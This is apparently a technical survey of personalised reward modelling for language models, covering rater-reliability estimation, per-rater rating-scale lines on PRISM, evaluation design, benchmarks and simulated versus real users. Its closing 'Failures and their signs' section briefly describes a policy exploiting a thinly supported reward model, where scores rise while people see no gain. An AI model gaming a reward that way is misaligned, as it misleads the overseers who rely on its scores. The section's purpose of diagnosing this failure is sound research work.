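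The standard deviation for each response doesn't measure how reliable a rater is. To calibrate a rater, a developer can fix the rewards of a few items and find the β that best explains the rater's choices between them. Developers can set these rewards most confidently for questions of fact or instruction-following, but a rater who reliably spots factual errors may still be inconsistent about tone.

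### Learning rewards and reliability together

If many raters judge overlapping items, a developer can estimate their reliability without knowing any correct answers in advance. Raters who agree with the general ranking get a higher β, and their answers then count more toward the ranking. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this with BoRaEM, a version of the EM algorithm. Each item has one reward shared by all raters, and each rater has a β between −1 and 1, which is negative if they tend to pick the worse item.

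The difficulty is that the sigmoid makes the likelihood awkward to maximise. BoRaEM's first step gets round this by giving each comparison a weight based on the current estimates:

κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), where η = β × d

Here d is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The weight is 1/4 when η is zero and falls as η moves away from zero. With the weights fixed, the objective is quadratic in the rewards and in each β, so each has an exact update.

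The second step alternates between those updates. Each worker's β becomes

β = ½ Σd / (Σκd² + 1)

where the sums run over that worker's comparisons, and the 1 comes from a prior that pulls β towards zero. Suppose a worker with a current β of 0.8 has judged four pairs, each with a reward gap of 2, and picked the better item three times. Then ½ Σd = 2 and Σκd² = 3.32, so the new β is 2/4.32 = 0.46. Without the prior it would be 0.60. A worker who picked the worse item three times would get −0.46. BoRaEM then holds β fixed and solves a set of linear equations for the rewards. Answers from workers with a β near zero barely affect the result, and answers from workers with a negative β count in reverse.

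After each round, BoRaEM shifts the rewards so that they average zero, divides them by their root mean square, and multiplies every β by that root mean square. This fixes the unit of the reward scale, so the β values can be used to compare workers but not to measure how consistent they are in absolute terms. The proof that each round ends near its best solution also restricts the rewards to between −0.1 and 0.1, where even a perfect worker picks the better item at most 55% of the time.

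Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two collections of crowdworkers' judgements with known answers. Workers chose the older of two faces in FaceAge and the harder of two texts in Passage. The table shows how often each method put two items in the right order. CrowdBT is a 2013 method that also estimates each worker's reliability.

| Data | Workers | Comparisons | Bradley–Terry, all workers equal | CrowdBT | BoRaEM |
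|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceAge | 4,091 | 250,249 | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Passage | 624 | 11,763 | 68.0% | 70.0% | 69.6% |

The gains are small. On FaceAge, this is partly because the organisers had already removed workers who failed on pairs with large age gaps. Estimating reliability mattered more when the researchers added artificial spammers, who clicked at random, always picked the same side of the screen or gave reversed answers. As spammers rose to 44% of all workers, BoRaEM and two similar methods stayed the most accurate, while the plain Bradley–Terry model became much less accurate.

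In simulations with no reversed raters (every β was between 0 and 1), estimating reliability made the ranking worse when data was sparse. BoRaEM did worse than the plain Bradley–Terry model because it had 500 extra parameters to estimate, one per worker. The smallest of these datasets had 2,000 comparisons. That is four per worker, about as many as a new chatbot user might provide.

### Reliability that varies with the rater or the question

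BoRaEM can estimate a worker's reliability only after that worker has given some answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) instead learns a function that predicts a rater's reliability, β, from attributes such as age and gender. It also learns one shared reward as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, so it can score new responses, whereas BoRaEM scores only a fixed list of items. Training alternates between the reward and the reliability function because each is easy to fit while the other is fixed.

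Liu and colleagues fix the scale by requiring part of the reliability function to be known in advance. For example, the developer might set everyone's baseline β to 1 and learn how each attribute shifts it. That baseline is an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

The formula could also take features of the question, such as its length, as inputs. That would capture the difference between easy and hard questions, but it would violate the simplifying assumption Liu and colleagues make for language models, that the context is independent of the prompt and responses.

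Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do let errors vary from one response to the next. They work with single ratings such as likes. For each response, μ is the chance that a truly good response gets a bad mark, and ν is the chance that a truly bad one gets a good mark. Then

P(marked good) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(truly good) + ν

If people mark good responses as bad 30% of the time (μ = 0.3), bad responses as good 10% of the time (ν = 0.1), and 46% of all responses as good, then the true share of good responses is (0.46 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 60%. But we observe only the 46%, which many combinations of μ, ν and the true share could produce. Pan and colleagues therefore add a few clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. They train a network to estimate μ and ν for each response so that the labels reconstructed from these estimates resemble the clean labels on similar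 responses.

### Minority tastes scored as errors

BoRaEM and the method of Liu and colleagues each fit a single shared reward, so they can treat a minority taste as an error, as the trust values of Hosseini and colleagues can. Suppose every user in the invented population has a β of 1 and answers questions 1 and 2 equally often, an unlimited number of times. The table shows the result of fitting one shared reward and a separate β for each type, with type A's β fixed at 1.

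| Type | Weights (thoroughness, warmth) | True β | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 1 | −0.64 |
| C | (0, 2) | 1 | −0.16 |

The model scores type B as adversarial and type C as close to random, although both choose just as consistently as type A. The shared reward is also wrong. It has weights of 1.84 for thoroughness and −0.37 for warmth, so it penalizes warmth, which no type dislikes. Type C users prefer the warm response 88% of the time, but the model predicts 51%.

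The shared-pair method has the same weakness. If a developer decides that the plain response is the worse one in question 1, the formula gives 2 for type A, −1 for type B and 0 for type C, which are just the three types' weights on thoroughness.

Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two reasonable replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They suggest that an annotator who prefers empathy may be departing from a true preference for practical help. That simplification might be acceptable for a general-purpose model, but it would discard the individual preferences that a user-specific model needs to learn. Freedman and colleagues, who also assume that all raters share one reward, warn that estimates of β could correlate with education or cultural background, leading a system to ask some groups fewer questions.

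### Evidence that separates taste from error

Repeating a question helps identify random clicking. Type C users are split 50/50 on question 1, but on question 2 they match their own earlier answer 79% of the time. A random clicker matches it 50% of the time on both questions. The developer should swap the order of the responses in the repeat, since a person who always picks the left one would otherwise look perfectly consistent. The test needs many repeats when preferences are weak. Type B users match their earlier answers 61% of the time, and it takes nearly 90 repeats for that rate to be two standard errors above chance.

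Related questions can test a user's consistency, and the user can't answer them by recalling an earlier answer. For example, a user might compare a long response with a medium one, the medium one with a short one, and the long one with the short one. A user who clicks at random gives circular answers 25% of the time, such as preferring long to medium, medium to short, and short to long. If each step in length adds one unit of thoroughness, type A users give circular answers 3% of the time and type B users 13%. Type B users disagree with the majority, but their answers still mostly form a consistent order.

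Neither check catches someone who understands the question and deliberately answers backwards, because reversed answers are as consistent as honest ones. Detecting this requires an anchor on which people's preferences hardly differ. In another example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks to reschedule a meeting to 10 AM, and one of the two replies says 2 PM. A type B user will choose the reply with the correct time, and an adversary will choose the other.

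Anchors also let a developer fit a personal reward and β together. The developer assumes that everyone values the anchors equally, which fixes the scale, and lets the other weights vary from person to person. Suppose a user picks the right reply on 73% of anchors with a reward gap of 2. The log-odds are 1.0, so β is 0.5. On question 1, the same user picks the plain response 62% of the time, so the log-odds for thoroughness are −0.5 and the weight is −0.5 / 0.5 = −1, which matches type B's. A model without anchors would have estimated the weight as −0.5. The calculation assumes the user is as attentive to matters of taste as to meeting times.

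When a new user has given few answers, a prior over both tastes and errors can largely determine what a developer infers about them. Suppose the user answers two questions four times each, choosing the plain response three times on question 1 and the warm response three times on question 2. One developer assumes that everyone shares type A's reward, but allows a 5% chance that a rater clicks at random and a 5% chance that a rater reverses type A's answers. Another allows the same chances of error but divides the remaining 90% among types A, B and C in their usual proportions.

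| Explanation of the eight answers | One shared reward | Three types |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 16% | 1% |
| Type B | not considered | 68% |
| Type C | not considered | 21% |
| Clicks at random | 37% | 4% |
| Reverses type A's answers | 48% | 6% |

The first developer concludes from the same answers that the user is probably unreliable, while the second concludes that the user probably prefers short, warm replies. Which conclusion is better depends on whether the list of types is right, because a preference missing from the prior will still look like an error.

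### The rating-scale map

Many systems ask for a score instead of a choice, and people use scores differently. The simplest rating-scale map is a straight line:

score = slope × reward + offset

The offset is the score a rater gives a response with a reward of zero, and the slope is the number of points the rater adds for each unit of reward. If two responses have rewards of 0 and 2, a rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 70 scores them 70 and 80, while a rater with a slope of 25 and an offset of 30 scores them 30 and 80. The two raters agree on the rewards, but a pooled model would treat the 40-point gap between their scores for the first response as a disagreement.

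*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimates these lines for individual raters. It first trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons. Then, without changing that model, it fits a line for each rater from the model's outputs to the rater's scores, using partial pooling to shrink each slope and offset towards the population mean.

In PRISM, where people scored replies from 0 to 100, raters' offsets had an estimated variance of 115.7 (a standard deviation of about 11 points), and the noise in a single score had a standard deviation of 23.5 points. If a rater's own average is used to measure the offset, pooling gives that average a weight of 115.7 / (115.7 + 23.5²) = 0.17 after one score, 0.51 after five and 0.81 after 20. For example, if the population's average offset is 60 and a new user's first five scores point to 80, the model should use about 70.

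Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six scores each, fitting the lines on part of each person's scores and predicting the rest. The error is the root mean squared error in points.

| Rating-scale map | Error | Compared with one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.0% better |
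| Separate lines with partial pooling | 23.33 | 8.6% better |

Most of the improvement came from fitting a separate line for each rater, and partial pooling added 0.40 points. Even the best predictions were typically off by more than 20 points. The gain was smaller when the test was harder. It was 7.6% when the model predicted each person's later scores from earlier ones, and 5.9% when it predicted scores in a conversation it had not seen. On the second of these tests, the persona method P-GenRM gained 8.1%, but it needs more computation per prediction.

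### Why the ranking of responses stays the same

The model predicted which of two responses a person would prefer with 68.34% accuracy, whether it used a single line or personal lines. The accuracy was the same because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two rewards. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but this did not change the measured accuracy.

Personal lines can still matter in training, where the size of a reward difference counts as well as its sign. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero, so the gain came from a minority of cases. Raj attributes the gain to raters with unusual offsets. However, an offset cancels when the model subtracts one response's score from another's, so the slopes seem a more likely cause.

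The offsets account for most of the improvement in predicted scores. Adjusting them alone cut the error by 7.46%, out of a total reduction of 8.58%, while adjusting the slopes alone cut it by 0.74%. The gain from the offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's outputs. It comes from learning that some people give high scores and others low ones, which requires no knowledge of what they like. On PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, either adjustment alone made predictions worse, but the two together cut the error by 9.66%.

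A slope also mixes a user's taste with how they use the scale. Suppose every user in the invented population adds 10 points for each unit of personal value, and the shared reward model measures only thoroughness. Type A users get a slope of 20, type B users −10 and type C users 0, although all of them use the scale in the same way. Partial pooling then pulls type B's slope towards the positive average, and with few scores the estimate may become positive, wrongly implying that a type B user likes thorough answers. Raj's analysis suggests that this problem matters in practice, since it attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values and little to rating noise.

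An offset is similarly ambiguous. Someone who scores every reply at 30 may be a harsh marker or may dislike all the replies. The distinction doesn't affect which reply the system should choose for that person, but it matters if a company compares satisfaction between users.

### Calibrating the scale of a new user

For a new user, the method starts with the population's single line and needs about five scores to improve on it. With around three scores, personal lines with partial pooling were less accurate than the single line, so Raj recommends waiting for five. Without partial pooling, a personal line needed 20 scores to match the single line's accuracy. A developer could shorten the wait by adjusting only the offset at first, since three scores give a very uncertain estimate of the slope.

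Demographic information is a poor substitute for scores. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English could explain raters' slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. This is some reason to doubt that the attributes Liu and colleagues use would predict much about a new user's reliability, although a slope and a β are different quantities.

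Personal lines made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. If members of a minority group rate less often, partial pooling will move their estimates furthest towards the average. Raj recommends checking the results for such raters separately.

A developer can run a small pilot and estimate the likely benefit with a formula that uses the variance between raters, the noise and the number of scores per person. The formula predicted a gain of 8.43% on PRISM, where the actual gain was 8.58%. It failed on MultiPref, predicting 17.96% when the actual gain was 0.47%. MultiPref uses a five-point scale, and scores on such a short scale don't follow the bell curves that the formula assumes.

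The choice of reward model matters as well. On PRISM and PluriHarms, the method reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried. Raj also tested it on HelpSteer2, which scores each response on five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, and treated the qualities as five raters. With reward models trained on the coherence scores, the error on coherence fell by 42% for one base model, Phi-3-medium, but rose by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi models gave nearly the same score to many responses, and a slope fitted to scores that barely vary is mostly noise. Checking the spread of a reward model's outputs before fitting personal lines would have revealed this problem in both.

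## Testing a reward model on new users

Personal rating lines improved Raj's predicted scores but didn't change which response the model ranked first, so a method can look useful on one measure but not on another. The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of measure, because a user-specific reward model has to work for people whose answers it wasn't trained on.

### Holding out users and prompts

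Shenfeld and colleagues divide their data four ways, by user and by prompt:

| | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the training data | Training set | Validation set |
| New users | Calibration set, for adapting the model | Test set |

They learn the base functions from the training set, fit each new user's weights on the calibration set, and then predict that user's choices in the test set. If they held out only users, the model could score well by memorising which response in each pair most people prefer. For example, if 80% of people prefer one response, a model that has memorised this will be right about 80% of new users, even if it has learned nothing that applies to other responses. If they held out only prompts, they would be testing the model on people whose weights it had already fitted.

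Mistakes in preparing the data can make a method look much better than it is. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that LoRe's released code does not reproduce its PRISM results because of a known problem in how the dataset was prepared. This probably explains why LoRe's ten-point lead over a pooled model became a small deficit when Cai and colleagues ran their own comparison.

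Developers should also keep test users out of every decision about the model, including the choice of penalty. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* set aside a fifth of its participants at a time and used only the rest to write the criteria for scoring responses, weight each criterion and choose the penalty.

### Accuracy at each number of answers

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers the new user has given, so developers should plot accuracy against that number, starting from zero. The plot should also include at least two baselines, a pooled model and a per-user model. The pooled model's line is flat because it ignores the new user's answers. The per-user model starts at 50% and rises slowly. A good user-specific model should match the pooled model at zero answers, beat it after a few, and stay ahead of the per-user model until the user has given a great many.

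Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF, a pooled model and a per-user model on simulated users. With fewer than ten answers from a user, PReF scored 10 to 15 points higher than the pooled model on a scale where guessing scores 50. The per-user model needed more than 500 comparisons from one user to reach its full performance.

Plotting the model's performance with each user's weights swapped for someone else's, as Eldagla and colleagues did, also helps separate the value of personal weights from the value of better shared functions.

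Every point on the curve should use the same users and the same test pairs. Otherwise, the points for 20 or 50 answers will include only people who were willing to answer that many questions, and those people may be easier to predict.

### User-averaged accuracy and calibration

Most studies report user-averaged accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions for each user, averaged over users:

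user-averaged accuracy = (1/U) × Σ (correct predictions for user i / test pairs for user i)

If accuracy is averaged over all answers, users with many answers dominate the result. Suppose a model gets 75% of one user's 910 test pairs right, and 55% of the pairs from nine other users, who have 10 each. Its accuracy over all answers is 73%, but its user-averaged accuracy is 57%, which better describes what a new user can expect.

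Accuracy measures only whether the model picked the right response. Rules for choosing questions also depend on the predicted probabilities, so the probabilities need a separate test. Developers sort predictions into bands, such as 60% to 70%, and compare the average predicted probability in each band with the share of predictions that were correct. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

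A reward model can be calibrated for a population but miscalibrated for every individual in it. In the invented population, the pooled model predicts that every user has a 62% chance of picking the thorough response on question 1. Its calibration error is zero because 62% of all choices are for that response. But the true probabilities are 88% for type A users, 27% for type B and 50% for type C, so the prediction is off by an average of 26 percentage points per user.

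When users have few test answers, it is better to group them by their fitted weights and check calibration within each group than to compute the error separately for each user. With only ten answers from a user, a perfectly calibrated prediction of 62% would still appear to be off by about 12 points on average.

### The ceiling set by repeated answers

Randomness in a user's choices limits how accurately a reward model can predict them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when participants rated one response much better than the other, they picked it again three days later in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%). When they rated it only slightly better, they picked it again in 17 of 29 (58.6%). The paper's reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences for participants who were not in its training data, which the researchers describe as approaching people's own consistency.

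The ceiling could be higher than the repeat rate, though it can't be lower. If people pick their favourite equally reliably on every question, a repeat rate of 73.9% implies that they pick it about 85% of the time (0.846² + 0.154² ≈ 0.739). A model that always predicted the favourite would also be right about 85% of the time, because randomness affects only one choice in that comparison instead of two. At the other extreme, if people always give the same answer on 48% of the questions and choose at random between the two options on the rest, the repeat rate and the best possible accuracy are both 73.9%.

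If tastes stayed the same for three days, the true ceiling for these comparisons is therefore between 74% and 85%. The repeat rate is based on only 46 repeated answers from ten people, so it could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

Researchers can raise the ceiling by discarding hard questions. The 72.8% covers only the 291 comparisons with a strong preference, out of 821 usable judgements. Discarding the rest is reasonable for learning, but a deployed system also has to serve people whose preferences are slight.

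Nobody has properly measured how accurate a reward model could be on PRISM, given that people rate inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". These repeats were accidental and many involve trivial messages, so we can't tell from them whether 65% accuracy on PRISM is close to the limit. Asking each test user a few questions twice would answer this.

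### Bad scores that arise by chance

A good average can hide users whose preferences the model predicts poorly, so researchers often report the accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of users. With few test pairs per user, chance alone makes this accuracy look alarmingly low. The table illustrates this for a model whose true accuracy is 65% for every user.

| Test pairs per user | Users scoring 40% or less | Average score of the worst tenth |
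|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 37% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 100 | Practically none | 57% |

On PRISM, MRM's accuracy was 37.9% for the tenth of users it predicted worst. Rezk and colleagues extracted about 22 comparisons per training participant from that dataset, and Cai and colleagues kept half of each person's data for testing. If Cai and colleagues had a similar number of comparisons, they tested each user on about 11 pairs, and chance alone could explain that score.

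A simple check is to split each user's test answers in half, find the tenth of users for whom the model is least accurate on one half, and measure its accuracy for those users on the other half. If their low scores were due only to chance, the model's accuracy for them should return to about the average.

Developers can also subtract the variance expected by chance from the observed variance in users' scores. With ten test pairs per user and an accuracy of 65%, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the observed standard deviation is 18 points, users' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of about 10 points (√(18² − 15²)).

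### Answers that cluster by user

Answers from the same person resemble each other, so 15 answers from each of 28 people give less information than one answer from each of 420 people. In Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteer study, the 95% confidence interval for the 67% win rate was 57.4% to 76.6%. If all 420 answers had been independent, it would have been 62.5% to 71.5%, less than half as wide.

The ratio of the two widths is 2.1, and its square, about 4.6, is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. The study therefore had the precision of about 92 independent answers. For m answers per person,

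design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. Here m is 15, so ρ is about 0.25. This fits the wide differences between the volunteers' individual results.

Collecting 150 test answers from each volunteer instead of 15 would have reduced the margin of error only from 9.6 points to about 8.9. Doubling the number of volunteers would have reduced it to 6.8. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between volunteers, so researchers who estimate an interval by resampling their data should resample whole users rather than individual answers.

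Detecting small differences between methods takes far more data than most studies collect. Suppose two reward models disagree on 10% of test pairs, and one is one percentage point more accurate. Even if the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only with about 3,800 or more test pairs. A test with 420 pairs could detect a difference of about three points.

### Personalized RewardBench

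Few public benchmarks were built to separate personal taste from general quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to do so with 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, the StackExchange collection that Zhang and colleagues also used. Each question comes with about five criteria describing what the person who asked it wanted. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote two answers to each question, one that met the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

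Five annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and a final checker sent problematic ones back to be rewritten. The table gives the range of average ratings across the benchmark's three subject areas.

| Quality | Answers that meet the criteria | Answers that avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the person's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |
| Factually correct | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevant | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
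| Helpful | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |

The preferred answers are rated higher on every general quality, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, although the gap on personal criteria is by far the largest. The ratings therefore don't fully support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the person. A model with no information about the user can use the general differences to pick the preferred answer. Some of the personal criteria are also common sense. In one example, a person with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most readers would have expected in a good answer.

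This helps explain why general reward models did fairly well without any information about the user. The best score was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development. Gemini also wrote the answers, which may have helped it.

Given the true criteria, Gemini chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time, which shows that the answers do follow or violate those criteria. But a reward model in use would have to infer the criteria from the person's history, and nobody knows how well that can be done.

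Ma and colleagues also trained five methods on Chatbot Arena comparisons and tested them on the benchmark. Four are personalised, and the fifth, a Bradley–Terry model, is the pooled baseline. The table shows their accuracy with and without a user profile, averaged over the three subject areas, for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Meta's language model.

| Method | 3B, no profile | 3B, profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, profile |
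|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

The Bradley–Terry model without a profile has the highest score. Skywork, a general reward model of the larger size, averaged 68.5% with no further training, more than any 8-billion-parameter model in the table. Profiles raised accuracy in 12 of 15 cases on the larger model but only 5 of 15 on the smaller one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the personalised methods, because they were trained on one kind of conversation and tested on another, and some needed substantial changes to run on this benchmark.

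Adding a user's past posts to the input made predictions worse for general reward models, which had never seen such input in training. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn the posts into a list of the user's likely criteria, and gave the reward model that list instead. This recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached with no information about the user.

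The benchmark tests how well a model can guess someone's wishes from old posts, the cold-start case with no comparisons. It has only one question per user, so it cannot measure how accuracy changes with the number of answers or how consistently a model serves one person.

### Whether accuracy predicts better responses

Developers want an accurate reward model because they expect it to produce responses that the user likes. Rezk and colleagues tested this link for personalised reward models. They used reward-guided decoding, in which the language model writes one word fragment at a time and the reward model adjusts the score of each candidate:

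score = log-probability under the language model + λ × personal reward

Here λ sets the strength of the reward. The researchers then checked how often the combined score ranked the user's preferred response above the rejected one. They call this rate policy accuracy.

On Reddit TLDR, Kendall's τ between the reward models' accuracy and their policy accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of methods that both measures rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. At 0.31, the two measures agree about which of two methods is better 65% of the time, and at 0.08 only 54%. These estimates are rough because the comparison included only eight methods. LoRe was the only method that clearly beat the language model with no reward.

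The pooled reward model was the most accurate on PRISM. On a single pair from each of 139 new users, it scored 77.9%, and the personalised models scored between 52.8% and 74.3%. On all of those users' test pairs, the pooled model scored 64.5% and the best personalised model scored 62.7%. Every method did worse on the full set, so the single pairs were probably easier than the rest.

Rezk and colleagues also built Pref-LaMP, a test with a known right answer. A language model writes a title for a research abstract in its author's style, and the researchers compared each generated title with the author's actual title. The table gives results for a language model with 3 billion parameters. Word overlap runs from 0 to 100, and the last column shows how often each reward model scored the title generated with it higher than one generated without any reward.

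| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | Word overlap with the author's title | Wins by its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 85.0% | 45.1 | 99.9% |
| Pooled model, reward averaged over the whole text | 84.7% | 36.4 | 89.4% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 45.1 | 73.8% |
| PReF, adapted for decoding | 51.5% | 45.0 | 56.1% |
| No reward model | | 44.9 | |
| Similar past examples in the prompt | | 46.8 | |

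Two reward models whose accuracy differed by 19 points produced equally good titles. Showing the language model some of the author's past choices worked better than any reward model, and the advantage grew to about three points with a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column shows that using a reward model to judge its own titles can be misleading. The pooled model that averaged its reward over the whole text scored its own titles higher 89% of the time, although they matched the authors' titles less well than titles written without a reward model.

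The rejected title in each pair belonged to a different paper, so a model could often pick the right one by topic, and high accuracy on this test is weak evidence that it learned the user's taste. Reward-guided decoding also requires the reward model to score unfinished text, while the accuracy test and most training data use complete responses. Best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of several complete responses, is much closer to the accuracy test. For general reward models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy strongly predicted best-of-N results across 113 models.

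There is little evidence for personalised models in best-of-N. Ma and colleagues ranked six general reward models by accuracy on their benchmark and by the quality of the responses they selected. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26, or 0.37 when they used the models for reinforcement learning. Neither is statistically significant, because with six models a correlation has to reach about 0.89. The least accurate model, which was close to chance on one subject, came second in both tests of response quality.

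### Simulated and real users

Researchers often simulate users with language models because studies with real people are slow and expensive, but the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions.

| Comparison | Simulated users or automatic judges | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Share preferring a response that drew on the user's stored memories | 67% (language model as judge), 81% (reward model) | 45% |
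| PReF against a pooled model on PRISM | 10 to 15 points ahead | 1.8 points behind |
| PReF's responses against the default | 80% won after 10 answers | 67% won after 15 answers |

The first row comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people judged answers to their own past questions, and covers the comparisons on which they had a strong preference. The automatic judges saw the same memories and matched the person's choice 58% and 53% of the time. Always choosing the response written without memories would have matched 55% of the time. A company relying on those judges would have concluded that personalisation was popular, although people more often preferred the response without it.

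In the second row, the simulated figure uses PRISM's participants but not their choices. Rezk and colleagues examined the data and found that a language model had supplied exactly 50 judgements for every pair. The figure for real people comes from their own test on the participants' actual choices, for which they had to modify PReF. The two figures also use different measures of accuracy. The last row compares different prompts and default models, so only the first row is a like-for-like comparison.

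In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four language models predicted whether researchers would be satisfied with personalised reports. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer, even with each person's papers, past activity and six examples. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on customer-service-style tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, rarely showed frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did, which made the AI agents look more successful than they were with people.

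Simulated users remain useful for finding bugs and for testing conditions that real data can't provide, such as 50 judgements of every pair. Researchers can run the same experiment on real and simulated users to learn how far to trust the simulated ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) pairs its human study with two versions of simulated users based on the same participants' profiles. In one version, the simulated user ranks four transcripts of the participant's real conversations. In the other, it holds its own conversations with all four models before ranking them. Comparing both versions with the human rankings can separate errors of judgement from errors in how the simulated user behaves in conversation.

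### Failures and their signs

Some failures appear only when the system starts producing responses. For example, it can exaggerate a mild preference until the response is worse than one with no personalisation. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* varied how strongly the instructions told the language model to use a person's memories. People preferred the personalised response in 43% of comparisons when the instructions were cautious, 39% when they were ordinary and 35% when they were aggressive. A weighted sum can cause the same problem, because even a small negative weight on length favours the shortest answer available.

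A policy can also exploit a reward model where the user's answers provide little support for its scores. Ma and colleagues trained a small language model with each of their six reward models, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Two of the six left the language model worse on average than before training. Another raised the language model's score on lifestyle questions from 0.15 to 0.36 but cut its score on society and culture from 0.14 to 0.02.

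| Failure | Signs in a test | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to a few answers | The model fits the support answers almost perfectly, but its accuracy on held-out answers is lower after one to five answers than after none | Pull the user's weights harder towards the population mean |
| A prior that will not yield | Accuracy stops rising with more answers, and the per-user model overtakes it | Allow more variance between users, or add base functions |
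| Personalisation that only tracks general quality | Accuracy stays the same when users get each other's weights, and the gain disappears on pairs that divide opinion | Compare with a stronger pooled model, and test on contested pairs |
| Amplified extremes | People's approval falls as personalisation gets stronger, and responses go beyond anything the user has judged | Limit the strength, or use an ideal point instead of a weight |
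| A policy exploiting a thinly supported reward | The reward model's scores keep rising while people or an independent judge see no improvement | Penalise departures from the starting model, and ask the user about the new kind of response |
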